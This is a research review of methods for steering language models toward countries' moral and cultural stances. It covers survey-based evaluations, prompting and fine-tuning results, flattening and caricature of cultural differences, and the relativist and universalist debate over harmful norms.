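Questions on which cultures agree test for the opposite error, predicting a cultural difference that doesn't exist. If 95 per cent of people in both countries say it is wrong to leave a frail parent without food, naming either country should barely change the model's answer. A model that gives 95 per cent for one and 75 per cent for the other has made this error. Real surveys contain such questions. Across the 55 countries in one round of the World Values Survey, average views on stealing property and on violence against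 other people hardly differed, while average views on sex before marriage differed a great deal.

The remaining two tests hold back either questions or countries during training. Holding back questions shows whether the model has learned more than a list of answers. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) divides 21 survey questions in this way, and its test questions deliberately include one with high agreement, one that people contest and one that is culturally sensitive. Holding back countries is harder, because the model has to work out a country's views without seeing any of its answers. Cao and colleagues' test sets included a group of eight African countries and another of eleven countries with medium GDP. Holding back a whole region prevents the model from copying the answers of neighbouring countries.

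### Naming the country

The simplest way to steer a model is to name the country in the prompt. In 2024, Tao and colleagues asked GPT models to answer as an "average human being" from a given country, and placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries by two broad dimensions of values. That wording describes a central tendency, so it suits the first meaning of a stance better than the second.

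Wedgwood and colleagues ran a broader test with newer models. They took 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 countries and seven languages, and asked each one in four ways. The first only translated the question into the local language. The second added "I am from" and the country. The third told the model to answer as if it came from there, and the fourth asked how someone from there would answer. These are the average steering gains, measured against each model's answer to the plain English question:

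| Model | Language only | User's country | Speaking as a member | Predicting a member's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for three of the four models, which fits the earlier finding that models predict opinion better than they reproduce it in their own answers. The last two prompts are nearly paraphrases, since both ask the model to guess what one person from the country would answer. They should have had similar effects, but GPT-5.4 gained more than twice as much from one as from the other. The prediction prompt's results may understate what the models can do, because all four prompts ended with an instruction to pick the option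 closest to "your view" if unsure.

The gains are small next to the starting distances. GPT-5.4 began 0.343 from the survey data, and its best prompt removed about a fifth of that distance, while Claude's removed about 6 per cent. The models' answers changed much more than their distance from the survey data did. When predicting, GPT-5.4 gave answers that were an average of 0.261 from its original ones but only 0.073 closer to people's. Gemini's figures are hard to compare with the other models' because it gave a usable answer to only 79 per cent of the prediction prompts, against 97 per cent for GPT-5.4.

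But the remaining distance exaggerates the models' errors. The total of 21,008 responses works out at one per model, prompt, question and country, so the researchers compared a single answer with a whole population's answers, which it cannot match if people disagree. For most questions they used Wasserstein distance, scaled so that the two extreme answers are 1 apart. Even the best possible reply for country B, "wrong", is 0.25 away from the population's answers. GPT-5.4's average distance of 0.270 could therefore be close to the lowest possible, depending on how much people disagreed on the real questions.

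Under this scoring, a stance can also mean the median answer, the one in the middle when everyone lines up in order of their views. The median is always the single answer with the lowest Wasserstein distance. If we pool countries A and B, the shares are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, so the best-scoring reply is "only as a last resort", although it is the least common answer.

The gains varied widely between countries. Jordan had the largest gain from the prediction prompt for three of the four models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. Britain, Canada and the United States ranked low for every model. This may be partly because the models' default answers were already closer to those three countries, which left less to gain. That can't explain Qwen's results, because naming any of those countries moved its answers further from the survey.

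Gains also varied by subject. GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on religion and science but only 0.076 on morality and worldview, the largest category and the one closest to this report's topic. Qwen got slightly worse on democracy and on trust in institutions. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, familiar contrasts between countries better than differences that require detailed knowledge of their institutions.

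### Using the local language

The first column of the table gives little evidence that asking a question in a language such as Arabic, without mentioning a country, brings out views common among its speakers. Changing the language altered the models' answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on average, but three of the four models ended up slightly further from people who had answered the survey in that language.

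The prompts that began "I am from" shifted the answers by 0.15 to 0.17, so much of that change may come from the translation. It isn't clear that a bigger shift would be better, because the fact that a user writes in Hindi doesn't show what they think of care homes.

Wedgwood and colleagues tested three models built for particular languages, and none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting answers from its own region. On the three Arabic-speaking countries, the Arabic model Jais had an average gain of −0.022, while the four general models gained between 0.036 and 0.121. The Hindi model Airavata did best of the three, and about as well as Claude on India. Jais and the Russian model have only eight billion parameters each, so size may account for much of the difference. The results still suggest that fluency in a language is not enough for a model to learn its speakers' values.

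### Giving examples and scoring the options

Instead of naming a culture, a developer can describe its values and show the model some examples. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, developed a method called few-shot comparative regression ("few-shot" means that the prompt contains a few worked examples). It steers towards a profile of six moral concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each concern has a target between 0 and 1. The method has four steps:

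1. Find the five labelled questions most similar to the new one and put them in the prompt.
2. Show the model all the possible replies together, and have it explain and score how well each one reflects a single concern, such as loyalty.
3. Repeat this for every concern in the profile.
4. Have ordinary software choose the reply whose scores are closest to the profile.

Suppose a profile sets care at 0.5 and loyalty at 1. The model scores the answer "acceptable" at 0.67 for care and 0.17 for loyalty, and the answer "wrong" at 0.83 for care and 1 for loyalty. The straight-line distances from the profile are 0.85 for "acceptable" and 0.33 for "wrong", so the software picks "wrong". The model only scores the answers, which limits the influence of its own preferences on the choice.

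Adams and colleagues tested the method on the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of questions from the forum AskReddit with chatbot replies. Three crowdworkers had labelled the moral rules that each reply followed or broke. The table shows how often each method chose the reply closest to the target profile, along with results from a second dataset about the quality of replies, such as their helpfulness and length:

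| Test and model | Profile described in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|
| Moral replies: Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral replies: Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Quality of replies: Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Quality of replies: Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Picking between two replies at random would score 50 per cent, so the method's advantage on moral questions is real but small. A model more than 20 times larger did much better on quality but hardly better on morality. Noisy moral labels may partly explain this, since each reply had only three annotators.

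Examples helped only when they showed the model how to score. When the researchers described the profile and added examples of the correct choice, accuracy on the moral questions fell slightly for both small models they tried, from 50.1 to 49.4 per cent for one and from 54.1 to 53.7 per cent for the other. This fits the earlier finding that instruction-tuned models adapt poorly to examples of a person's answers.

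The method doesn't yet steer a model to a culture, because someone would first have to score that culture on six moral concerns. Most of the test profiles also match no one's actual views, since the researchers tested all 117,649 combinations of seven levels on the six concerns. A score of 0 for care, for example, means that a reply breaks rules about caring for others, not that it ignores them. Good accuracy across all these profiles would show that a model is flexible, but not that it can represent the much smaller set of outlooks that real communities hold.

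### Training on survey answers from one country

Prompts can only draw on what a model already knows about a country. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) instead created training data from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept the questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about personal habits or the state of the world. For their first release, they selected 100 people from each of 20 countries to match the country's mix of age, sex and education.

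A language model turned groups of each person's survey answers into requests for advice, each with one reply the person would prefer and one they would not. For example, an elderly Indian man's answers became a rice farmer's question about whether to switch crops during a drought. The preferred reply was that he should save water for his village. A second step expanded the short replies and put them in the style of an AI assistant. This produced about 500,000 examples, all in English.

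The researchers then trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. To avoid testing on the survey used for training, they compared the models with GLOBE, a study of more than 17,000 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE scores each society from 1 to 7 on nine dimensions, such as respect for hierarchy. The models answered 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on the same dimensions.

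Training reduced the models' average error for all five countries, by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India, from 1.30 points to 0.94). Telling the model the user's country reduced the error by only 1.4 to 6.3 per cent. Even when given the country's actual GLOBE scores, the model often did no better than the original, so a lack of information can't be the only reason that prompts work poorly.

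The survey answers themselves seem to matter. For India, 5,000 examples based on real answers cut the error by 18.1 per cent, while 5,000 examples generated from invented Indian personas cut it by 7.0 per cent.

Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also chose which of two replies was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The estimated chance that they chose the trained model's reply over the original model's was 72 per cent in India, 71 per cent in Japan and 58 per cent in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. The researchers had picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

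Most of the improvement may have little to do with the particular country. The real profiles of the five countries are 0.494 points apart on average, but the five trained models are only 0.089 apart, or 18 per cent as far. Because the error is a distance, replacing one country's model with another's can't change it by more than the distance between the two models. If the Indian model is about 0.089 from the Japanese one, the Japanese model must be within 1.03 points of India's real profile. It would then achieve at least three-quarters of the Indian model's improvement without any training on Indian answers.

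This suggests that every study of cultural steering should, as a control, score each model against other countries as well as its target country. The remaining error is also large. The Indian model is 0.94 points from India's profile, almost twice the average distance between two of these countries.

Agarwal and colleagues report the lost spread and attribute it to the training method, not the data. A simple classifier identified a person's country from the synthetic examples 78 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Training the model to imitate the preferred replies, instead of comparing pairs of replies, kept 23 per cent of the spread after one pass through the data and 30 per cent after two. *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, a study that trained models on answers from 12 countries, likewise concludes in its subtitle that post-training and survey fine-tuning erase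 variation between cultures.

These tests don't address disagreement within a country. The training examples include people with minority views, but the GLOBE test compares only averages. A model for country B that always answered "wrong" and one that gave a balanced mix of answers could get the same score.

### A shared task for three countries

The PlurVA-LLM 2026 shared task, a competition in which teams work on the same data, tests single models on value dilemmas from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, describe one team's entry, which trained Llama 3.1 8B on all three countries together:

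| | China | Indonesia | Sri Lanka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 0.500 | 0.662 | 0.756 |
| Accuracy after training | 0.785 | 0.715 | 0.916 |

The two rows aren't directly comparable. The first-row figures match fractions of 158, 74 and 41 questions, so they probably come from a much smaller sample than the 5,475 test questions. The improvement for China is too large to be sampling error, but the improvement for Indonesia could be.

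The Indonesian data include five citizens' judgements on each dilemma, so the team could compare two ways of training. Training on only the majority's answer gave an accuracy of 0.651, and training on all five votes gave 0.689. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke attribute the improvement to the minority judgements that the second method preserves, but it may also have come from having five times as many training examples. The model still gives only one answer to each question, so the test can't show whether it represents the minority.

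The competition reports one combined score, but the team asked for a different kind of stance in each prompt. In the Chinese prompt, the team asked for the option that best fits a named core value and mainstream judgement in Chinese society. In the Indonesian prompt, it asked for the majority's judgement on dilemmas built around Pancasila, the official philosophy of the Indonesian state. In the Sri Lankan prompt, it asked whether a statement was correct and socially appropriate. A model could do well on the Sri Lankan questions by knowing what schools teach. Adding 85 school-exam questions, mostly on civics, raised the Sri Lankan score from 0.873 to 0.890.

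The last increase, from 0.890 to 0.916, probably has nothing to do with values. Each Sri Lankan question has two statements, and in the training data the first was correct 74 per cent of the time and the second 37 per cent. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke made the model accept the first statement more easily and the second less easily. They acknowledge that this adjustment may depend on the order of the statements. Shuffling the statements would probably remove the benefit.

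Training on all three countries together also worked better than training a separate set of added weights for each, with average accuracy of 0.796 versus 0.770 before the final adjustment. Part of that difference comes from the extra exam questions. But Indonesian accuracy also rose, from 0.687 to 0.715, so the Chinese and Sri Lankan examples seem to have helped the model answer Indonesian questions. As with PLURAL, some of what the model learned must apply to all the countries, even if it is only how to answer this kind of question. The competition's test questions are new but come from the same three countries, so the results can't show how the model would do on a fourth.

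### Recovering moral differences between countries

A model can get closer to every country's average and still misrepresent which countries resemble each other. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models capture these resemblances. It used average national views on 19 moral issues, such as divorce and tax cheating, from the World Values Survey, and on eight issues from a 2013 Pew Research Center survey.

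The researchers measured a model's moral stance by comparing the probabilities it gave to pairs of sentences, such as one stating that abortion in the United States is always justifiable and one stating that it never is. They then used software to group countries with similar moral scores, once using the survey's scores and once using the model's. They compared the two groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance. On the World Values Survey, the best model scored 0.29 and the other four scored between −0.07 and 0.03. No model scored above 0.13 on the Pew data.

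The models did no better when the researchers asked directly about differences between countries. The researchers named two countries and an issue, and checked whether the model rated "similar" or "dissimilar" as the more likely description of the countries' judgements. Accuracy was between 49 and 51 per cent for every model on both surveys, and two of the models gave nearly the same answer every time.

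Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that current models compress moral differences between cultures, but their evidence can't support this because the largest model they tested was a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Their comparison of variances is also doubtful for any model. The variance between countries was 0.075 for the survey scores and at most 0.021 for the models' scores, but the models' scores are differences between log-probabilities, which have no fixed relation to a survey scale. The grouping test doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all of a model's scores by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.

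The survey averages also contain an error. The researchers replaced missing answers with 0 so that they wouldn't affect the averages, but the original scale runs from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). A missing answer therefore counted as stronger disapproval than an answer of 1. If a tenth of a country's people skipped a question and the rest averaged 5.5, the recorded average would be 4.95. Countries where more people skip sensitive questions would look stricter than they are. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) uses the same two surveys but places missing answers at the midpoint of the scale, which makes countries with strong views look more moderate. Leaving out the missing answers would avoid both errors.

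*EvalMORAAL* scores models on all 1,357 combinations of country and issue, and *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a separate score for each country and issue. This keeps more detail than one moral score per country. But a correlation over all the combinations can be high even if the model misses the differences between countries. A model that gave stealing the same harsh rating in every country, and divorce the same milder one, would agree fairly well with the surveys, because people in most countries judge stealing more harshly. Testing whether a model captures how countries differ requires correlating its scores with the surveys across countries, one issue at a time.

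The best evidence on newer models comes from Wedgwood and colleagues, who compared GPT-5.4's predictions with each country's deviation from the world average. The model largely put the countries in the right order on religiosity, with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco well above the average and China, Canada and Britain well below it. It was roughly right on gender equality, though it overestimated how egalitarian Canada and Argentina are. It did badly on trust in institutions, greatly overestimating trust in India and missing the unusually high trust that people in China report.

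## How cultural steering fails

The five versions of Llama trained on PLURAL's survey data ended up much more alike than the five countries are. Shrinking real differences like this is called flattening. The opposite error, exaggerating differences, is called caricature. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can react strongly to a group's name while showing larger differences than real respondents do.

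### Caricature and flattening

A model's average distance from each country's answers reveals neither error. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, therefore compare the countries with one another:

1. For each question, average the countries' answer shares to get a centre, counting every country equally.
2. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) between each country's shares and the centre, and average over countries and questions.
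3. Do this for the model's answers and for people's answers, then divide the model's figure by the people's.

A score of 100 per cent means that the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. Lower scores indicate flattening and higher scores indicate caricature. Here is the measure applied to two hypothetical models on the care-home question, with shares for "acceptable", "only as a last resort" and "wrong":

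| | Country A | Country B | TV between the two countries | TV from the real country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| Caricature | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 364% |
| Flattening | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3% |

The flattening model hardly distinguishes the two countries, but it is closer to each of them than the caricaturing model is. A developer who looked only at the distance from the real country would choose the flattening model.

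Both errors are smaller than the scores suggest, because Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence grows roughly with the square of a difference. When Chae and colleagues moved real countries' answers 60 per cent of the way towards the centre, the countries kept 40 per cent of their differences, but the score fell to 15 per cent of its original value.

They then tested four open models on six questions from the World Values Survey and on a personality questionnaire. Each model played 300 people per country under each of three prompts. These are the survey results for the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B:

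| Prompt | JS from the real country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439% |
| Short character profile | 0.123 | 61% |
| Detailed persona | 0.085 | 27% |

The other models followed a similar pattern. Naming only the country gave scores from 184 to 501 per cent, and detailed personas gave 14 to 59 per cent. The detailed personas had the lowest JS in six of the eight combinations of model and questionnaire, but were the most flattened in all eight.

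The country-only prompt is identical for all 300 simulated people, so it gives the model little basis for varying its answers within a country. This lack of variation alone can produce a high caricature score. A model that always answered "acceptable" for country A and "wrong" for country B would score 404 per cent, even though each answer matches that country's majority. Much of the measured caricature may therefore come from missing disagreement within countries rather than errors about how countries differ.

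The detailed personas flatten differences between countries because the software drew their religion, politics and values from the same list for every country. Simulated Kenyans were therefore about as likely to be religious as simulated Australians. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that this design may explain part of the result. They did not test the obvious remedy, which is to draw personas from each country's own survey data.

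Chae and colleagues suggest also checking whether the model puts the countries in the right order, because a model that gave country A's answers for country B, and B's for A, would still score 100 per cent on their measure.

A program that ignored the country and always gave the six-country average would do better than even the best model in the table. Its JS would be 0.022, about a quarter of the best model's. Only one of the six survey questions, the one about abortion, asks whether an act is justifiable, so the figures could differ for moral questions.

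*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, a 2025 study, found flattening when prompts contained no detailed personas. Models' answers for all countries sat close together, near the middle of almost every value dimension. A model then scores well on a country whose real values are near the middle, even if it has no information about that country.

Training on survey answers can make flattening worse. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. The models' agreement with other people's answers rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the average difference between simulated people from different countries, which was 17.5 to 31.2 points before training, fell to less than 11. Among real people it was 37.9. On a question about trust in people of another nationality, 54 per cent of real people said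 they trusted them somewhat, while nearly all the trained models answered "Do not trust very much" every time.

The loss of variety is clear, but not all of it should be called cultural. Two people from different countries would often disagree even if both countries had the same distribution of answers, so the measure includes ordinary disagreement within countries. The agreement score also compares one model answer with one person's answer, which rewards a model for repeating a safe choice. The researchers suggest that training concentrates cultural information in fewer of the model's internal units, though they concede that they haven't shown this to be the cause. They offer no remedy, but the most promising one is probably to train and score models on whole distributions of answers, as Spectrum Tuning does.

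Flattening may not be visible in a single reply. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), three models adapted maths problems to different languages and regions. They swapped in local names, foods and places but kept reusing the same few, and variety fell in all 21 combinations of language and model. A teacher who read only one problem might still find it suitably local.

### Descriptions from the outside

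A model can match a group's answers and still describe its members in a way they wouldn't recognise. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that models are likely to misportray demographic groups and understate the differences within them. They support this with studies of four models and 3,200 participants across 16 identities. They also warn that prompts naming an identity can essentialise it, treating it as though it determined what a person thinks.

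Cultural steering probably fails partly because most text doesn't record where its author is from. A woman who writes about her mother has no reason to mention her nationality, but a foreign journalist who writes about care homes in her country will name the country in the first line. A model given the country's name may therefore draw more on the journalist's writing than on the woman's.

Survey scores can't detect this, because they measure only the verdict. A researcher could instead collect reasons from people in country B, ask people elsewhere to guess those reasons, and check which set the model's reasons resemble more. Members of the group should also judge the model's replies. The evaluators of the PLURAL models chose the reply "more typical" of their country's values, but a stereotyped reply can easily seem more typical. It would be better to ask, as OvertonBench does, whether a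 reply represents the rater's own view.

Wang and colleagues urge caution about replacing human participants with models in any task where identity is relevant, which clearly includes answering questions about a culture's moral stance.

### Tests that change with the format

Irrelevant text in a prompt and the layout of a question can both shift a model's moral answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversing the order of the answer options or having the model reply with a number instead of words. These changes often moved the model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher who reversed the options could therefore conclude that the same model resembles a different country.

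The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. Each gave a single answer on a four-point scale, so the smallest possible change on any question was 0.33. Moving one step on about a third of the questions is enough to exceed 0.114. A country's average comes from many people, so it can change by much smaller amounts.

The researchers also told the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. With a prompt adapted from earlier work, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the countries' answers were from one another. The ratio was 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised using real answers.

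The 6.14 figure seems too high. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.114, two countries typically differ by about 0.16 on a question, and 6.14 times that is almost the full length of the scale. Random answers would be only about 0.4 away from a country's real answers. The ratio of 1.94 is more believable, and it still means that another country's answers would usually predict a country's views better than a model told to imitate it.

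Adding one answer option can reverse a conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and reported that it valued lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. Without a neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added "No preference", it chose that option every time.

Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the test's format produced the apparent bias. But the neutral answers don't show that GPT-4o would treat countries equally if it had to choose between them, for example when ranking applications for aid. The more useful format is the one that matches how people will use the model.

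In a test of whether a few cultural dimensions can predict the rest, grouping countries by only one or two of six dimensions produced groups that matched those based on all six little better than chance, for both real and simulated countries. A model that matches country B's views on care homes may therefore be wrong about its views on divorce, and testing more topics is the only way to find out.

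Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their questions and formats before seeing results, and that other people then try to overturn the findings. They accept that models may be stable in particular circumstances, and don't claim that cultural tests are worthless. Dillion and colleagues point to recent benchmarks in which larger models were generally less sensitive to formatting. But size alone doesn't remove the problem, since the five models that Khan and colleagues tested included the very large Llama 3.1 405B.

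### The country label and the person

A model that guesses users' values from their nationality can override what they have told it. Suppose a man from country B says he has found a good care home and his mother is happy to move there. A model that still judges his views by the survey will lecture him about his own culture.

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how models choose between a cultural norm and a personal preference that conflicts with it. In one scenario, an Indian dining norm is to wait for the host, but the guest would rather start while the food is hot. Mistral 7B almost always chose the norm, even when both people preferred to ignore it. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4-mini allowed the preference most often.

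The country affected the models' answers more than the person's age or gender did. On average, models allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings and followed norms more often in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. A user who mentions India may therefore get less support for an unusual choice than one who mentions Canada.

Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States what they would do in 63 scenarios and what would be socially appropriate. Participants agreed with one another least when the scenario was set in their own country. The researchers suggest that people notice more variety at home and rely on simpler pictures of unfamiliar cultures. Agreement among outsiders is therefore weak evidence that they understand a norm, and a model that learns mostly from outsiders' descriptions may pick up their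 false confidence.

None of the models was good at identifying which scenarios divide people. The highest correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.24. Giving the model a participant's country, age and gender did not reliably improve its predictions. It reduced the error in the predicted share of people choosing the preference from 0.188 to 0.146 for Qwen, but increased it from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek.

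These scenarios are mostly about etiquette, and a language model wrote the preferences. They also allow only two choices, while people often compromise. For example, a guest could ask the host whether to start.

The best remedy is to give the user's words priority over the country label. *NORMCRAFT* (2026) describes a system that writes out the relevant cultural norm so that people can inspect it. Its ethics statement recommends presenting norms as expectations that apply only in some contexts, and letting users explain their circumstances, contest a norm or decline advice based on it. The man from country B could then say that the norm doesn't reflect his view and still ask how to tell his brothers.

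### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose people in country B mainly care whether a care home is good, while a model mainly considers whether the parent agrees to go. If every test question describes either a good home with a willing parent or a bad home with an unwilling one, the model and the people will agree on every question, but they will disagree when the parent is willing and the home is bad.

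Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, measured this kind of difference in organisations. They estimated how much weight an organisation and a language model each gave to each fact by fitting the same statistical model to the organisation's past decisions and to the language model's decisions on the same cases. They then compared the two sets of weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. In the care-home example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 for people and 0.1 and 0.9 for the model have a similarity of 0.22.

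The first test used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Ten models were scored on how similarly to the court they weighed the facts, and their scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. These scores had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy. Models that weighed the facts differently from the court usually reached different verdicts too, so comparing verdicts would have identified most of them.

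The second test used old decisions about consumer credit in Germany. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 9 per cent of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 per cent, yet their accuracy was 53.5 and 48.3 per cent. Models with similar accuracy can therefore follow very different policies. But both were about as accurate as guessing, which would have been right half the time, so this isn't a case of models giving right answers for the wrong reasons.

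Describing the organisation's weights in the prompt helped in the court cases, where it raised Claude Haiku's similarity by 0.68. It helped much less with credit, where no model got above 0.21.

Two organisations provide little evidence about cultures. A court issues one decision per case, but people in country B weigh the same facts differently from one another, and an average of their weights might not match anyone's. The method also covers only the facts that researchers choose to code, and it misses cases where one fact matters only in combination with another. Researchers could still adapt it by varying the quality of the home, the parent's wishes and the family's income, asking people and a model to judge each version, and comparing the weights group by group.

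The credit test also raises the question of whether a model should be faithful to a bank's policy. The bank's decisions gave weight to applicants' sex, marital status and whether they were foreign workers. After the researchers described the bank's policy, the models gave more weight to legitimate facts such as the length of the loan, but four of the five gave less weight to foreign-worker status. Weller and Barkett can't tell whether the models were resisting discrimination or failing to follow the policy. They point out that a perfectly faithful model might reproduce the bank's discrimination.

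### Harmful norms and dissenters

A model that reproduces a culture's views perfectly can do similar harm. In the country where 70 per cent of people think a wife needs her husband's permission to work, a woman might ask for her culture's view on taking a job. A model that gives the most common answer would tell her to ask her husband for permission.

Describing a norm as a culture's stance can also hide disagreement within that culture. The 70 per cent could consist of 90 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, in which case half of the women, whom the norm restricts, reject it. A model that presents the norm as the culture's stance favours the majority's view over theirs and implies that dissenters belong to the culture less than supporters do. Reporting the split between men and women would be more accurate, but it wouldn't settle what the model should advise.

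#### The relativist defence

Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to some set of standards, such as a society's. On this view, a developer in California who calls the norm wrong is only applying California's standards. Model output that states the norm accurately is therefore not a mistake, and blocking it imposes one society's morality on another.

The problem with relativism is that it implies a dissenter can't be right. If her society's standards settle the matter, a woman who says she needs no permission is mistaken until enough of her neighbours agree, and then she becomes correct though her reasons haven't changed. The defence also requires her society to have one set of standards. She may belong to a city, a religion and a generation that each take a different view, and relativism doesn't determine which of them the model should follow.

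Relativism doesn't establish that developers should defer to another culture's norms. The claim that everyone should respect other cultures' norms is itself a universal moral claim, which relativism rules out. A relativist can reply that respect for other cultures is part of the developer's own standards, but those standards may also condemn the norm in question.

A more modest and better argument for deference is that developers come from a few countries and often misunderstand the others, so they should be slow to overrule people who know the local circumstances. But the dissenters know them too, so this is a reason to listen to them as well as to the majority.

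#### The universalist reply

Universalists think some moral claims hold everywhere. If a woman has a right to decide whether to work, her neighbours' disagreement doesn't remove it. Universalism explains how a dissenter can be right before anyone agrees with her, and why a model shouldn't tell her to obey a norm just because it is popular.

The drawback is that someone has to decide which claims are universal, and people easily mistake their own customs for universal ones. A developer from country A might sincerely believe that expecting children to look after their parents at home violates the children's freedom. If the developer builds that belief into the model, its advice to people in country B, where most people hold that expectation, will treat it as an abuse.

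Universalists don't have to block the norm completely, since a model can report that the norm exists without endorsing it. A complete block would also stop a novelist from getting help with dialogue for characters who hold the norm.

#### Limiting which stances users may request

The middle position limits some requests according to what the user wants the model to do:

| Request | What the model does |
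|---|---|
| Report what people think about wives working | Gives the shares, and says who disagrees |
| Play a father who opposes his daughter's job | Plays him in fiction or research, and makes clear that it is a role |
| Advise a woman on whether to take a job | Explains the risks she may face, but doesn't tell her that she needs permission |

The limit applies only to norms that deny people basic rights, so all three care-home views stay available for every kind of request. Weller and Barkett similarly propose that a model should adopt an organisation's legitimate policies and resist illegitimate ones. *NORMCRAFT* recommends that when a cultural expectation conflicts with what a user says they need, respect for individual agency and protection from harm should guide the response.

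This position seems the best of the three for advice, because the woman learns the facts about her neighbours without the model endorsing their views. However, it relies on a short list of universal claims, and a relativist can still object to each one. It also deliberately makes the model less faithful, so a developer who reports a steering gain should say which questions the limit affects. People can also disguise their purpose. A husband could ask for a speech by a traditional father, remove the label and show it to his wife as the model's opinion.

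The hardest case is a woman who accepts the norm and asks for help living by it. Refusing would override her own view to protect her freedom to decide. Helping her seems right if the limit exists to stop other people from imposing their opinions on her. A universalist may answer that she accepts the norm only because she has never had a real alternative, or says she accepts it only because her husband is reading over her shoulder. The model usually can't check either from a conversation, so the developer has to choose between sometimes patronising women who mean what they say and sometimes helping to enforce a rule on women who don't.

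## Where the three targets conflict and how they can be combined

A developer might combine the three targets to try to avoid the weaknesses of each. This is easier when the model can write at length, state percentages or answer for a named group. No single short reply to the care-home question can meet all three.

### Conflicts on the care-home question

A reply with one paragraph on each of the three views meets the Overton target, but it gives equal space to "wrong" and "acceptable", although 10 per cent of people in country A answer "wrong" and 60 per cent answer "acceptable". If a researcher counts each paragraph as a third of an answer, the total variation distance (TV) between the reply and country A's survey answers is 0.27. On a stricter reading, which treats the whole reply as one answer, the distance is 1, because the model always gives a three-part answer that no survey respondent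 gave.

A model that samples one verdict in country A's proportions has a TV of zero from country A, but it shows each user only one of the three views. If a developer steers the model to country B's most common answer, "wrong", the reply also omits the views of four in ten people there. The steered model's TV is 0.4 from country B and 0.9 from country A.

These conflicts arise only where people disagree. In the example of leaving a frail parent without food, 95 per cent of people in both countries agree. If the developer leaves out views held by fewer than 15 per cent of people, the Overton reply contains only the majority view, a sampled verdict nearly always matches it, and naming either country leads to the same view.

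Where people do disagree, giving the model more freedom can make two targets compatible:

| The model may | Targets that become compatible | Reply to the care-home question |
|---|---|---|
| Write at length | Overton and steerable | Country B's stance, labelled as such, followed by the other views |
| State percentages | Overton and distributional | All three views, with 60, 30 and 10 per cent beside them |
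| Answer for a named group | Steerable and distributional | "Wrong" in six out of ten replies about country B |

The first row works when a user wants to know about country B, but not when they ask the model to speak as someone from there, since that person would be unlikely to list the opposing views. The second row meets the distributional target only loosely, because the model reports the shares rather than reproducing them in its own answers. The third row works only if "country B's stance" means its full distribution.

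With all three freedoms, a model asked about country B could give the three percentages and the main reasons behind each view. That answer comes close to meeting every target, provided someone has surveyed people on the question and collected their reasons.

The model could also meet the Overton and distributional targets exactly by listing all three views and then recommending one, drawn at random with country A's probabilities. Its coverage would be 1, and the TV of its recommendations would be 0. But the recommendation would still depend on chance, so a reply can meet both targets and be bad advice.

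### From steering to the other two targets

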